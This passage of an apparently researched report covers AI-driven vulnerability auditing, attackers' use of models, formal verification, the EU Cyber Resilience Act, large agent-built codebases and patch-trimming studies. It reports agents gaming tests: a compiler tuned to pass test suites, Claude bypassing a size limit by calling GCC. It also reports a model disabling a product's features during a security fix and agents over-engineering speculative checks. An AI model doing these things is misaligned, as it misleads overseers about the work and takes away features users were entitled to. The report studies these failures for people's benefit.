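Garrity (2026), writing for the security company VulnCheck in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked an earlier version of the published records. Claude had rated 91.5% of the findings as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% of them that highly. Garrity also doubted the confirmation rate, because the records contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This count is weaker evidence, since Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when an edit to its details creates a new entry. Bruce Schneier was more suspicious, objecting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*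 that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic had withheld the details.

### The Firefox results

Mozilla's experience is more convincing because Mozilla found and fixed the flaws in its own browser. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities that the model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity. One bug was 15 years old and another was 20, though people and automated tools had been testing the code for years.

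Mozilla had tried AI audits before with older models, which read the code and listed suspected flaws. Too many of the suspicions were wrong. The newer system works more like a coding agent:

1. It directs a model to one file and tells it that the file contains a bug.
2. The model forms a theory about the bug and writes a test case that should trigger it.
3. The system runs the test, and the model revises or drops the theory if nothing happens.
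4. Other software removes duplicates, and engineers assess and fix what remains.

Many copies of an AI system can run at once on separate machines. Together they could review all the Firefox files that Shin and colleagues' model flagged, which would take one engineer years.

Mozilla still needed people to fix the bugs. It fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code. Few projects could find that many engineers. Mozilla also saw some attacks fail because an earlier design change had ruled out a whole class of flaw, so auditors and engineers did not have to deal with each flaw separately.

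Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) write in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that Mozilla continues to use AI models to find and fix security bugs. They warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security, because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover themselves. Mozilla used to group the memory-safety flaws it found under a single CVE, but it now issues a separate advisory for each.

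### What AI auditors miss

An audit can't show that no flaws remain, however many it finds. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (November 2026) reported on 81 more flaws in Firefox, which Mozilla had been scanning since the spring. Some may have been in newer code, but probably not all of them were.

The curl project shows that a scan with few findings does not prove that code is secure. Mythos Preview's scan of curl produced five findings. According to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability. Stenberg announced the result on 11 May in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). Researchers then searched for more vulnerabilities with other AI tools. In his weekly email of 12 June, Stenberg counted eighteen vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. AISLE, a security company that found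 six of them, says that this was the most CVEs ever issued for one release of curl.

Comparing independent audits could give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain unfound. Suppose one audit finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and five are on both lists. The first audit found a third of the flaws on the second list, so its 20 flaws may be about a third of the total, or 60. The two audits together found 30 different flaws, so about 30 would remain. The real number is probably higher, since two models trained on similar code are likely to find the same easy flaws.

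AI auditors also raise false alarms, and their suggested fixes can be harmful. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg (2026) reviewed 45 findings from another AI scanner. Five were vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. One finding was wrong, and its proposed fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. Stenberg thought the reports were high quality overall, and curl uses AI reviews in addition to human ones.

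What reviewers catch also depends on the kind of flaw, and AI systems and people complement each other well on memory errors. Most of the CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, which suit an automated auditor because they crash the program or set off an alarm in a checking tool. Several of Mozilla's examples involve a program using memory after releasing it, a mistake that human reviewers in Chromium OS almost always missed.

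A missing permission check doesn't crash the program, so the auditor has to know that ordinary users shouldn't see the page, which may not be written down anywhere. AI systems can find such flaws, and the dashboard includes one that gave attackers full administrator access to the chat program Rocket.Chat. But agents write a lot of web code in languages such as Python and TypeScript, where memory errors are rare and permission mistakes are a larger share of the danger. The Firefox results may therefore make auditing agent-written code look easier than it is. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed most of the bugs behind the earlier claude.ai incidents.

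### Attackers can audit too

Attackers can use the same models to search for vulnerabilities. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel and developed 948 working exploits that gave an ordinary user greater privileges. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to these models, but Anthropic expects other companies to build equally capable ones soon. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* warns that attacks could become much more frequent if developers release such models without safeguards.

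A patch can help an attacker, because the changed lines show where the flaw was. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that Mozilla has seen signs that the Chinese model GLM 5.3 can use Firefox patches to work out how to attack older versions. Users who are slow to update are then in more danger than before the fix. Mozilla has released new versions of Firefox more often since September 2026, which gets fixes to users sooner.

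A flaw in a rarely read part of a large program used to be fairly safe from attackers because they didn't have time to read the code either. Now an attacker using AI may be able to scan a company's public code faster than the company can fix what its own scans find. The attacker needs only one usable flaw, while the company has to deal with every result and get the fixes to its users.

### Proofs that a computer checks

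Mathematical proof lets an auditor check code without reading all of it. Someone first writes a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. A person or an AI system then writes a proof that the code meets the specification, and a small program called a proof checker verifies every step. If the checker accepts the proof, the auditor can read the specification instead of the code, and nobody has to read the proof or trust its author.

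Suppose an agent writes 5,000 lines of code to control access to medical records, and many of the lines are unnecessary. The specification might say that the system shows a record only to users named on the patient's access list. A valid proof that the code meets this specification guarantees that it does, however long or ugly the code is. The unnecessary lines would make the proof harder to produce, but they couldn't hide a violation.

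The risk then is that the specification may omit something important. For example, if the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. Similarly, the rule about medical records doesn't stop one user from adding names to another patient's access list. It also doesn't cover someone who can crash the server or guess a diagnosis from the system's response time.

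Specifications can be long as well. The best-known verified program is seL4, a small operating system kernel whose developers completed the main proof in 2009. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, and the project it was part of took about 20 person-years. The top-level specification had about 4,900 lines and the C code about 8,700, so an auditor who read the specification instead of the code would save less than half the reading. Short security properties, such as one program being unable to read another's data, save much more reading when someone can prove them.

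Proofs also rest on assumptions about the hardware and any unverified code. Fonseca and colleagues (2017) tested three verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, mostly where the verified parts met the unverified ones.

AI systems could make writing proofs much less laborious, and a checker would reject their mistakes. Somebody would still have to decide what the program should do. If an agent writes the specification along with the code and the proof, it can misunderstand the user in all three, just as an agent that writes its own tests can. Most web applications have no written specification, so proofs are likely to help first with small, stable components such as encryption libraries and permission checks. Anderson wanted such a component to be small enough to analyse completely, and a proof comes closest to that kind of analysis.

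### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Some of this work is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that companies sell there. It requires manufacturers to design products to limit their attack surfaces, including external interfaces, but it doesn't limit the amount of code in a product. A manufacturer could therefore have a legal problem if it ships an unnecessary endpoint, but probably not if it ships 500 lines of unreachable helper functions.

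Manufacturers must also list the main components of their software, test it regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and give outsiders a way to report them. They have to do this throughout a support period, normally at least five years. If they learn that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, they must warn the authorities within 24 hours and send a fuller notice within 72. The reporting duties apply from 11 September 2026, and most of the others from 11 December 2027.

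The Act also forbids selling a product with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A company that scans its code with an AI system may get a list of several thousand possible flaws, and it will need people to work out which are real before it can sell the product.

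## Reports from large projects written mostly by agents

The controlled experiments used small programs, and most of the repository studies examined single pull requests. Since early 2026, several companies have let agents write whole programs of up to three million lines and have described how it went.

One working program proves that agents can build that kind of program, and a failed one can show how the work goes wrong. But companies rarely publish accounts of projects they abandoned, so these reports can't show how often agents succeed. Most of the builders work for companies that sell coding agents, and some of the critics sell ways to check code, so admissions that go against a writer's interest deserve extra weight.

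Four projects have detailed accounts by the people who ran them. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes a web browser that agents built at Cursor, and *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes an experiment at Anthropic. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) covers an internal OpenAI product, and *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) covers the translation of an existing program into another language.

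| Project | Lines | Time | Cost | Who read the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | Over 1 million or over 3 million | About a week | €10–15 million (outside estimate) | People largely stayed out |
| C compiler | 100,000 | Two weeks | Just under $20,000 | Agents, with Carlini working mainly on the tests |
| OpenAI's product | About 1 million | Five months | Unpublished | Mostly agents, with human review optional |
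| Bun port | Over 1 million | 11 days | About $165,000 | Two AI reviewers per change, with Sumner monitoring |

### Cursor's browser

Lin's first design gave all the agents equal status. Each one claimed a task in a shared file and locked the file while doing so. Twenty agents worked at the speed of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. When Lin loosened the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the code kept changing without much progress.

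In the design that worked, planner agents created tasks and worker agents completed them without considering the rest of the program. After each cycle, a judge agent decided whether to continue. Lin had also tried an "integrator" agent to control quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. Removing it was reasonable in a test of speed, but left no agent responsible for checking how the pieces fitted together.

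The browser could load real websites. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote that it "kind of works", according to *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Lin put the browser's size at more than a million lines, while R&D World gives 3.16 million. The higher figure may come from a later version or include files that Lin left out. At 500 lines an hour, SmartBear's suggested limit, one person working full-time would need about three years to read 3.16 million lines.

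Gregory Terzian, a maintainer of the browser engine Servo, did look at the code. R&D World quotes Terzian calling it "a tangle of spaghetti" with a design that could never support a real browser. AI-built browsers might one day compete with Servo, but Terzian didn't object to using AI to build one. Terzian advised having people set the patterns and letting agents add features that follow them.

### Anthropic's C compiler

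A compiler translates source code into instructions that a computer can run. Carlini assigned 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel. Each copy picked a task, completed it, merged its changes and started again in a new session. The copies ran almost 2,000 sessions in total.

Carlini put most of his own effort into the tests, because the agents would solve the wrong problem if the tests were wrong. The finished compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites and built a version of Linux that booted on three types of processor.

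New features and fixes to the compiler often broke things that already worked, even though Carlini had added automatic checks to prevent this. One early step in starting Linux on ordinary PCs requires code of no more than 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's output was over 60 kilobytes. Claude got around the limit by calling GCC, an established compiler, for that step.

Carlini noticed that AI-written code often repeats functions that already exist, so he gave one agent the job of merging duplicates. Another agent criticised the design and restructured the code. It is unknown how much these agents helped, because there is no second compiler built without them for comparison.

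In *The Claude C Compiler* (2026), Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang and now runs an AI infrastructure company, judged the compiler to be a competent textbook design. But Lattner thought several choices were aimed at passing the tests rather than handling C programs in general, and cited the project's reported bugs as evidence. This matters for security because a faulty compiler can silently put errors into every program it compiles, and an auditor who reads only those programs' source code won't see them.

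Carlini, who used to break into companies' products to test their security, wrote that the idea of programmers releasing software they had never personally checked was "a real concern".

### Scores for the published code

Cursor and Anthropic both published their code, so outsiders could measure it. Software Improvement Group, a Dutch company that sells software assessments and a code-monitoring platform called Sigrid, scored both programs from 1 to 5. It also scored OpenClaw, the AI assistant with hundreds of security advisories, whose human maintainers decide on its structure and on what to merge. Software Improvement Group's *Agentic AI in software engineering works best with a human* (2026) gives these results:

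| Program | Maintainability | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| C compiler | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| OpenClaw | 3.1 | 4.4 |

An earlier analysis, Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026), placed the browser among the least maintainable 5% of programs. The company compares each program with more than 30,000 others and aims for a maintainability score of 4 in new systems. FastRender first scored 1.3, which fell to 1.1 after the company improved its analysis of large programs in Rust, the browser's language. The earlier analysis predicted that changes to FastRender would take about four times as long as changes to a program with a score of 4, but nobody has timed any.

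Such low scores are good evidence that the browser's code would be hard to work with, especially since Terzian reached the same view by reading it. The comparison with OpenClaw is much weaker evidence, because browsers, compilers and chat assistants are different kinds of program, and three examples can't separate the effect of human involvement from everything else that differed. The conclusion also suits the company, which ends the article by recommending "Sigrid-in-the-loop".

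The analysis did not check security. OpenClaw scored best by far but has many advisories, so well-organised code can still contain a lot of vulnerabilities.

Software Improvement Group's *State of Software 2026* (June 2026) estimates that the week's work cost €10–15 million in token fees, which AI companies charge for the text their models read and write. In February, the company had called the exact cost unknown and suggested "several million dollars". The June estimate works out at €3–5 per line, compared with about 20 cents for the compiler.

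The report equates €10–15 million with 50 to 75 years of a developer's work at €150,000 a year, but the correct figure is 67 to 100 years. In February the company had estimated that people would need about 110 years of work to write the same amount of Rust, so by its own figures the agents saved a lot of time but perhaps only 10–40% of the cost. Even that saving may be overstated, because the estimate of human effort is based on line count, and a human team would probably have built an equally capable browser with far fewer lines.

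Some press coverage left out the context. *AI coding tools raise debt & security risks, SIG warns* (Lagonsin, 2026) described a "software system" with nearly unmaintainable code, but didn't mention that the system was Cursor's browser, that Cursor had presented it as an experiment, or that the fees were estimated. A reader could easily mistake the browser for a business system that a company had paid for and hoped to use.

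### OpenAI's million-line product

OpenAI's team started in late August 2025 with an empty repository and a rule that people would write no code. Three engineers, later seven, described tasks to Codex, which wrote the product, its tests, its documentation and its internal tools. Five months later the repository had about a million lines, and hundreds of OpenAI employees had used the product. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

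The team merged about 1,500 pull requests, so each added an average of around 670 lines. At Lopopolo's rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, reading all the code at 500 lines an hour would have taken each engineer nearly five hours a day. The team instead had agents review one another's work and made human review optional. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* describes a stricter rule of no human review.

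Codex copied patterns already in the repository, including bad ones, which spread. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", but they couldn't keep up as the code grew.

They then wrote their preferences as rules. For example, agents must use shared functions instead of writing new ones, and must check the format of incoming data instead of guessing it. Codex regularly searches the repository for violations and opens small pull requests to fix them. An engineer can review most of these in under a minute, and they merge automatically.

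Automatic checks also enforce the program's structure. The team divided each area of the product into layers, and code in one layer may use only certain others. Code reaches login and similar services through a single interface. These boundaries reduce the number of interactions an auditor has to consider, and an agent can't ignore them to pass a test more quickly.

Codex sometimes rewrote part of a public package instead of importing it. This adds lines to the repository but may reduce the total code in the product. It also reduces the number of outsiders whose mistakes or malicious updates could affect the product. But Codex's version has fewer users who might notice its flaws than a popular package does, because only OpenAI uses it.

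OpenAI's published account includes neither the code nor any count of bugs or vulnerabilities, so outsiders can't tell how well the clean-up works. Lopopolo says the approach worked well through the product's internal launch, but admits nobody knows how well such a program will hold together over several years.

### The Bun port

Bun runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser. It has more than 22 million downloads a month, and Claude Code depends on it. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. Sumner, who created Bun and now works at Anthropic, used an unreleased Claude model to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust.

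The port began with three hours of planning, which produced a guide to translating each Zig pattern, and a trial on three files. Sumner then set copies of Claude to work on all 1,448 files. Within about two minutes they were using Git commands that interfered with one another's work, so Sumner banned those commands. The work then went too slowly, so Sumner split it among 64 copies, in four groups with separate working folders. The first complete translation didn't run and had about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents fixed before working through Bun's tests.

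Two other copies of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the changed lines, not the first copy's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In one case, an AI reviewer caught new code that released memory while another component was still using it, a kind of flaw that human reviewers often miss.

Sumner merged the port in May, and Claude Code switched to it on 17 June. Startup on Linux became 10% faster, but otherwise "barely anyone noticed" the change. Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the released program. Real use on that scale is much stronger evidence that the port works than a demonstration would be, though users, who tend to notice crashes, may not notice security flaws.

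The port also hasn't removed all the memory risks it was meant to address. Rust lets programmers turn off some of its protection in blocks of code marked "unsafe". In *Bun's million-line Rust rewrite is now mainline*, Vanek cites an analysis that counted 13,000 such blocks, about one for every 78 added lines, so an auditor looking for memory errors has many places to check. Sumner chose a literal translation so that the team could still recognise the code, and planned to reduce the unsafe parts later.

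The new version has nearly twice as many lines as the old one, but the extra lines aren't necessarily surplus. The Zig count leaves out comments, while the count of added lines may include them, and Rust may need more lines to do the same job.

The Bun port had advantages that a new program lacks. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, emphasises a motivated engineer who knew the code well, a very strong test suite and a large budget. Bun's tests contained about a million checks and were written in TypeScript, so the team could use them unchanged on the Rust version. People had already designed the program, too. The agents that built Cursor's browser had to design the program as well as write it, and they used an older model, so comparing the two projects doesn't show which difference mattered most.

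### Projects that move faster than people can read

Some later projects leave people even less time to read the code. In *71 posts tagged “agentic-engineering”*, Willison (2026) describes Amazon's new tool for imitating its cloud services on a developer's own computer. Agents made 29,684 commits in the project's first three weeks, or about one a minute, day and night.

Anthropic replaced Git with Scion, its own system, which seven people built with Claude's help. The move took five months. The company heavily uses AI reviewers to look for flaws, as Sumner did. According to Willison, Anthropic found these reviews very effective but sometimes short-sighted, and skilled engineers had to stop Claude from over-engineering parts of the system to guard against hypothetical problems. AI review can therefore lead to unneeded code as well as find bugs, because a check or fallback may be added for each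 imagined failure.

Jacob Sansbury is one of the builders of Spawn, an online game that lets players change its world by typing requests. In his account, relayed by Willison, agents change the live product every hour and use more than $3 million worth of tokens a month. The company treats an hour without a release as its most serious kind of incident, because unreleased changes pile up. Willison found it hard to imagine working this way on software where mistakes have more serious consequences.

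### Outages and breaches blamed on AI-written changes

To blame an outage or breach on AI-written code, an investigator has to identify the change that caused it and show that an AI system wrote that change. Journalists sometimes skip the second step when a company is known to use agents heavily.

A flaw called ClawJacked let a malicious website guess the password of an OpenClaw assistant running on a visitor's computer and take control of it. Software Improvement Group describes the flaw and says the maintainers fixed it within about a day, but doesn't identify who or what wrote the faulty code. OpenClaw seems to be largely AI-written, so an AI system may well have introduced the flaw, but that is an inference from the project as a whole.

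Sansbury reports that when Spawn had GPT-6 Astra apply fixes after a security review, everything stopped working. The model had reduced the attack surface by turning off the insecure features, which it marked to be turned on again later.

The account shows that AI-written changes disabled the product's features. Willison's retelling doesn't make clear whether players were affected or the company caught the problem first. Sansbury may be biased, because Spawn builds its product mainly with Claude and the story is about a model that competes with Claude, but Sansbury had little reason to invent a failure in Spawn's own product.

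Spawn's main protection is that it can undo a faulty change within 30 seconds. This works well for outages, which are easy to notice and usually end when the old code is restored. It helps much less with breaches, because an attacker may use a flaw for weeks before anyone notices, and undoing the change doesn't recover stolen data.

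## Reducing code volume by instruction, trimming and deletion

OpenAI's engineers couldn't keep up with cleaning their repository by hand, so they wrote rules for Codex to follow. Their account doesn't measure how well the rules worked. Other researchers have measured the effects of asking a model to change less, trimming a patch after the agent has finished, and deleting unused code from programs already in use.

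### Asking for smaller repairs

Zhu and colleagues' usual request to a model ended with "Fix and complete my function." In a second round, they tested adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" and left everything else the same.

Average excess edit distance, which measures how much larger a repair is than it needs to be, fell from 0.195 to 0.131. It fell in all 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points to 83.7%, with gains in 40 of the 50. The models that over-edited most generally had the most to gain:

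| Model | Excess without the instruction | Excess with it | Passed without it | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 High | 0.44 | 0.23 | 71.3% | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 72.3% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.5 High | 0.30 | 0.16 | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 High | 0.15 | 0.08 | 85.0% | 89.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 High | 0.07 | 0.06 | 91.2% | 93.0% |

Even with the instruction, GPT-5.5's excess was twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 without it, so choosing a different model can reduce excess code more than changing the request.

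Stricter instructions reduced the excess further. For one small model, Qwen3-14B, the original instruction cut it from 0.123 to 0.074. Asking for the smallest possible patch cut it to 0.035, and a limit of three lines cut it to 0.024, with little effect on the pass rate. But every bug in this test had a repair of one or two lines, so a three-line limit always left enough room. A real bug might need 20 lines, and whoever sets the limit usually doesn't know that in advance.

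Instructions seem to help less in large repositories. Luo and colleagues found that requests for minimal patches hardly reduced patch size on SWE-bench Verified. When they shortened the patches of four repair systems by prompting and other existing methods, the systems solved 49 to 217 fewer issues.

### Instructions for a growing program

Orlanski and colleagues tested longer instructions on SlopCodeBench, where agents extend their own programs over several checkpoints. An "anti-slop" version listed habits for agents to avoid, including heavy nesting, trivial wrappers and variables used only once. A "plan-first" version repeated much of that list and required agents to plan, write a simple solution, check it and then tidy it up. They tested both versions on GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

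The agents' programs started out cleaner, but the paper gives inconsistent figures for the improvement. According to the abstract, the instructions reduced initial verbosity (the share of wasteful or duplicated lines) and erosion (the concentration of complexity in a few functions) by up to a third. That is about right for verbosity but much too low for erosion, since the summary of results gives maximum reductions of 34.8% and 62.3% respectively. A later section gives 27.5–35.6% for verbosity and 34.3–57.6% for erosion with the anti-slop version, but these figures match the paper's averages over whole runs, not the starting code.

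The drop in erosion may overstate the improvement. The anti-slop instructions banned "god functions" (huge functions that do everything), and an agent can comply by splitting them up, which lowers erosion without removing any code.

Even with the instructions, quality worsened by an average of 1.3 percentage points per checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop instructions produced programs that ended cleaner than they began.

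The instructions also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1%. The loss of correctness is given as 2.3 percentage points in the paper's introduction, but as 2.4 for anti-slop and 3.6 for plan-first in its results section. A drop of 2.4 points is about five of the 196 checkpoints, and the paper lists one run for each setting, so chance could explain much of it. GPT-5.5 lost the most, falling from 14.8% of checkpoints solved to 9.2% with anti-slop and 8.2% with plan-first.

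Both sets of instructions discouraged "extra defensive checks". This could have contributed to the loss, because a task counts as solved only if the solution also handles errors correctly. Such an instruction is risky for an agent that writes code exposed to the internet, since the agent may leave out input validation along with unnecessary checks. Neither study measured whether instructions to write less made the code more vulnerable.

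### Why the two results are compatible

In Zhu and colleagues' test, the model received a nearly correct program and made one small change. "Keep the original code" is useful guidance for that task because most of the code is already correct. On SlopCodeBench, the agent began with an empty folder and had to write new code to add features at every checkpoint. There, keeping the existing code could mean building on a bad design.

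The instructions on SlopCodeBench made the code less messy at the start but did not slow the rate at which it got messier. Suppose one program starts with a verbosity of 0.30 and another, written with better instructions, starts at 0.20. If both rise by 0.013 per checkpoint, the second program takes about eight checkpoints to reach 0.30. The instructions are still worth giving because the second program stays cleaner than the first throughout, but somebody will eventually have to clean up both.

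### Surplus code left over from the search

An alternative is to let the agent finish and then shorten its patch. *TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) argues that much surplus code is left over from the agent's search for a solution. The agent keeps trying changes and running the tests until they pass, and nothing makes it go back and remove the changes that didn't help.

In one example, an agent program called SWE-agent tried three times to fix a memory leak in the Linux kernel and submitted a patch that changed 21 lines in five places. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they matched the developer's fix. A reviewer would have had to work out what the other 18 lines did before accepting the patch.

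Goel and colleagues' results suggest that failed experiments are not the main source of surplus code in newer models' patches. Agents wrote only 4% of the unneeded code blocks while exploring or reproducing a bug. When each agent's own tests first passed, the patches already contained 7,269 blocks, compared with 7,419 at the end, so most of the surplus was part of the first solution that worked.

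The two accounts overlap because they categorize changes differently. If an agent makes a change it believes is the fix, finds that the tests still fail and leaves the change in place, Mathai and colleagues would call that change residue from the search, while Goel and colleagues would probably count it as part of the fix.

### How TRIM shortens a patch

TRIM, the program that Mathai and colleagues built, needs the agent's record of its work as well as the finished patch. It replays the record, discards edits that the agent later undid, and groups the rest into attempts. An attempt is everything the agent changed between two test runs. TRIM then works from large pieces to small ones:

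1. It removes one whole attempt, starting with the latest, and runs the tests. If they pass and the patch is shorter, the removal stands. Otherwise TRIM puts the edits back and tries the next attempt.
2. It regroups the surviving edits by file and tries removing all the edits to one file at a time.
3. It tries removing each remaining edit on its own.

The full version repeats each step until it can't remove anything more. Removing any one of the remaining edits would then make a test fail, but removing two together might not.

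Consider the upload bug from the beginning, where an empty file crashes a web application. Suppose an agent fixes it in three attempts and leaves seven edits:

| Edit | Attempt | File | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | upload.py | Catch errors while reading a file |
| B | 1 | config.py | Raise the size limit |
| C | 2 | upload.py | Reject file names that point outside the upload folder |
| D | 3 | upload.py | Return an error message if the file is empty |
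| E | 3 | upload.py | Log the size of every file |
| F | 3 | messages.py | Add the text of the error message |
| G | 3 | helpers.py | Add a function that nothing calls |

TRIM removes attempt 3, but the test for empty files fails, so it restores that attempt. It then removes attempts 2 and 1, and the tests pass each time. Four edits remain. Next, it goes file by file. The tests pass without the change to helpers.py but fail without the changes to either of the other files. Finally, it tries removing D, E and F separately, and only E can be removed without failing the tests.

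The final patch consists of edits D and F. One pass through the three steps took nine test runs, whereas trying every combination of the seven edits would have taken 128. TRIM also deleted edit C, a security check.

### Results on kernel vulnerabilities and Python bugs

Mathai and colleagues ran TRIM on patches that four agent programs had written for Live-kBench, a set of 534 recent Linux kernel vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as correct if it stopped the crash and an AI judge considered it equivalent to the developer's patch:

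| Agent program | Patch length removed | Removed with whole attempts alone | Correct before trimming | Correct after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrashFixer | 32.9% | 16.4% | 22.5% | 23.4% |
| OpenHands | 26.6% | 13.3% | 21.5% | 20.4% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 26.0% | 17.4% | 20.0% | 19.7% |
| SWE-agent | 17.9% | 5.6% | 23.0% | 22.9% |

Removing whole attempts accounted for between a third and two-thirds of the total reduction. The rest of the surplus was in attempts that also contained something the fix needed, so abandoned attempts explain only part of the surplus.

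The change in correctness ranged from a gain of 0.94 points to a loss of 1.13, for OpenHands. Only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities had a correct patch before trimming, so that loss means about one in 20 of OpenHands's correct patches was no longer correct. The judge's scores may also favour trimming, because removing extra code tends to make a patch look more like the developer's. The scores wouldn't fall if TRIM deleted a useful check that the developer hadn't thought of.

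The results for ordinary Python bugs were similar. On 330 successful SWE-bench Verified patches, TRIM removed 20% of the changed lines in files that already existed. It shortened 93 of the patches and left the other 237 unchanged. Three of the shortened patches then failed the benchmark's hidden tests, a rate of about 3%. Eighteen became identical to the developer's patch.

When new files are included, TRIM removed 63.5% of the lines. Scratch scripts for reproducing bugs accounted for half of what it removed, and build and configuration files for more than a third. These patches came from Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025. Goel and colleagues found that newer models almost never leave scratch scripts in a finished patch, so the 63.5% figure is probably out of date.

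### Delta debugging and rewriting

Delta debugging is an older way to find the smallest set of changes that has some effect. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller introduced it in 1999 and first used it to find which of many changes had broken a program. To shorten a patch, the method needs only the patch itself, not the agent's record. It divides the changed blocks into groups, tests whether the fix still works without some of them, and divides the remaining blocks into smaller groups when it can't remove a whole group.

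On CrashFixer's patches, delta debugging removed 31.5% of the lines and TRIM removed 32.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But TRIM needed only about half as many test runs, about 2,600 compared with about 5,200. Each test of the Linux kernel takes around half an hour, so the slowest patch took more than 21 hours (43 runs) with delta debugging, while no patch took more than eight hours (16 runs) with TRIM.

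That is a lot of computing to save a little reading. TRIM removed an average of 5.6 lines per bug from CrashFixer's patches, which a reviewer could read in about 40 seconds at SmartBear's suggested limit of 500 lines an hour. Kernel developers probably read security fixes far more slowly than that, and a misleading line can waste more time than it takes to read. Trimming is much easier to justify for programs whose tests finish in seconds.

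Neither method can shorten a single clumsy edit, such as a ten-line loop where one line would do. RECAP, a system by Luo and colleagues, does this by rewriting the patch with a small AI model, trained partly on developers' concise patches that another model had padded. On average, patches from four repair systems had 242% more changed lines than the developers' patches before RECAP and 4% more afterwards, and the systems solved at least as many issues as before. However, rewriting a patch can introduce new mistakes, while trimming it leaves only code the agent had already written.

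### Asking an agent to do the trimming

Mathai and colleagues also asked an AI agent to shorten patches and gave it access to the tests. It failed in 3.8% to 44.9% of cases, depending on what information it received and which agent program had written the original patch. Some new patches were longer than the originals, some changed the wrong files, and some brought the bug back.

The trimming agent did worst when it was given only the record of the original agent's work. It failed least often when given only the finished patch, but then it removed just 2.1% to 5.5% of the code. Mathai and colleagues describe the trimming as agents minimising their own patches, although the researchers mostly used a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, to trim patches by models such as Claude Opus 4.5.

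Goel and colleagues got better results with a narrower request, asking 17 models to justify every block in their own patches and drop the ones they couldn't justify. This broke only 1.8% of the patches. About two-thirds of the dropped blocks were unneeded, but the models found only 36% of the unneeded blocks. Having a model choose which blocks to delete is apparently much safer than having it write a shorter patch.

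### Untested security checks

TRIM deleted edit C in the upload example because no test uploaded a file with a dangerous name. The edit may have been the only thing preventing an attacker from overwriting files elsewhere on the server. A program that uses only tests to evaluate code cannot distinguish an untested security check from a useless line.

Goel and colleagues' data show how often this kind of mistake could happen. They examined 3,559 blocks of the agents' code that the tests didn't require. In 35% of cases, the developer's patch behaved the same way as the block, so those blocks were probably real parts of the fix that nobody had tested.

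Goel and colleagues also tried trimming patches using only the tests an agent would normally have, namely its own and the project's existing ones. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, but more than half of the blocks it removed were needed, judging by the benchmark's tests and the developer's patch. About one patch in nine then failed the benchmark's tests, a much higher rate than TRIM's three failures in 330 patches. The difference may come from the models or from the size of the pieces removed. The trial was also much larger than TRIM's, with 2,495 patches.

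The kernel results depend on even weaker testing. While trimming those patches, TRIM tested them only with a script that reproduced the original crash. If a patch blocked two routes to the same flaw and the script used only one of them, TRIM could delete the code that blocked the other.

Deleting a security check is more dangerous when the patch adds a feature than when it fixes an unrelated bug. After the bug fix, the program is no less secure without the check than it was before the patch. But suppose an agent adds a page that displays invoices, along with a check that the user owns the invoice. If every test logs in as the owner, the tests pass without the check, and the trimmed patch lets any customer read any invoice. Mathai and colleagues tested TRIM on repairs, so their results don't show how often this would happen with new features.

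Before trimming any code, a team could reduce the risk by writing tests for requests that the program must refuse. It could also show each proposed deletion to a reviewer before making it. That would use up some of the reading time that trimming saves, but a reviewer can judge a list of proposed deletions faster than an auditor can discover that a check is missing.

### Deleting dead code from programs in use

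Companies were deleting unneeded code automatically before coding agents became common. Meta reported in 2023 that its system, SCARF, had deleted more than 100 million lines over five years. Google said the same year that its system, Sensenmann, had deleted nearly 5% of the company's C++ code. Both systems combined a map of references between pieces of code with records of which code had run.
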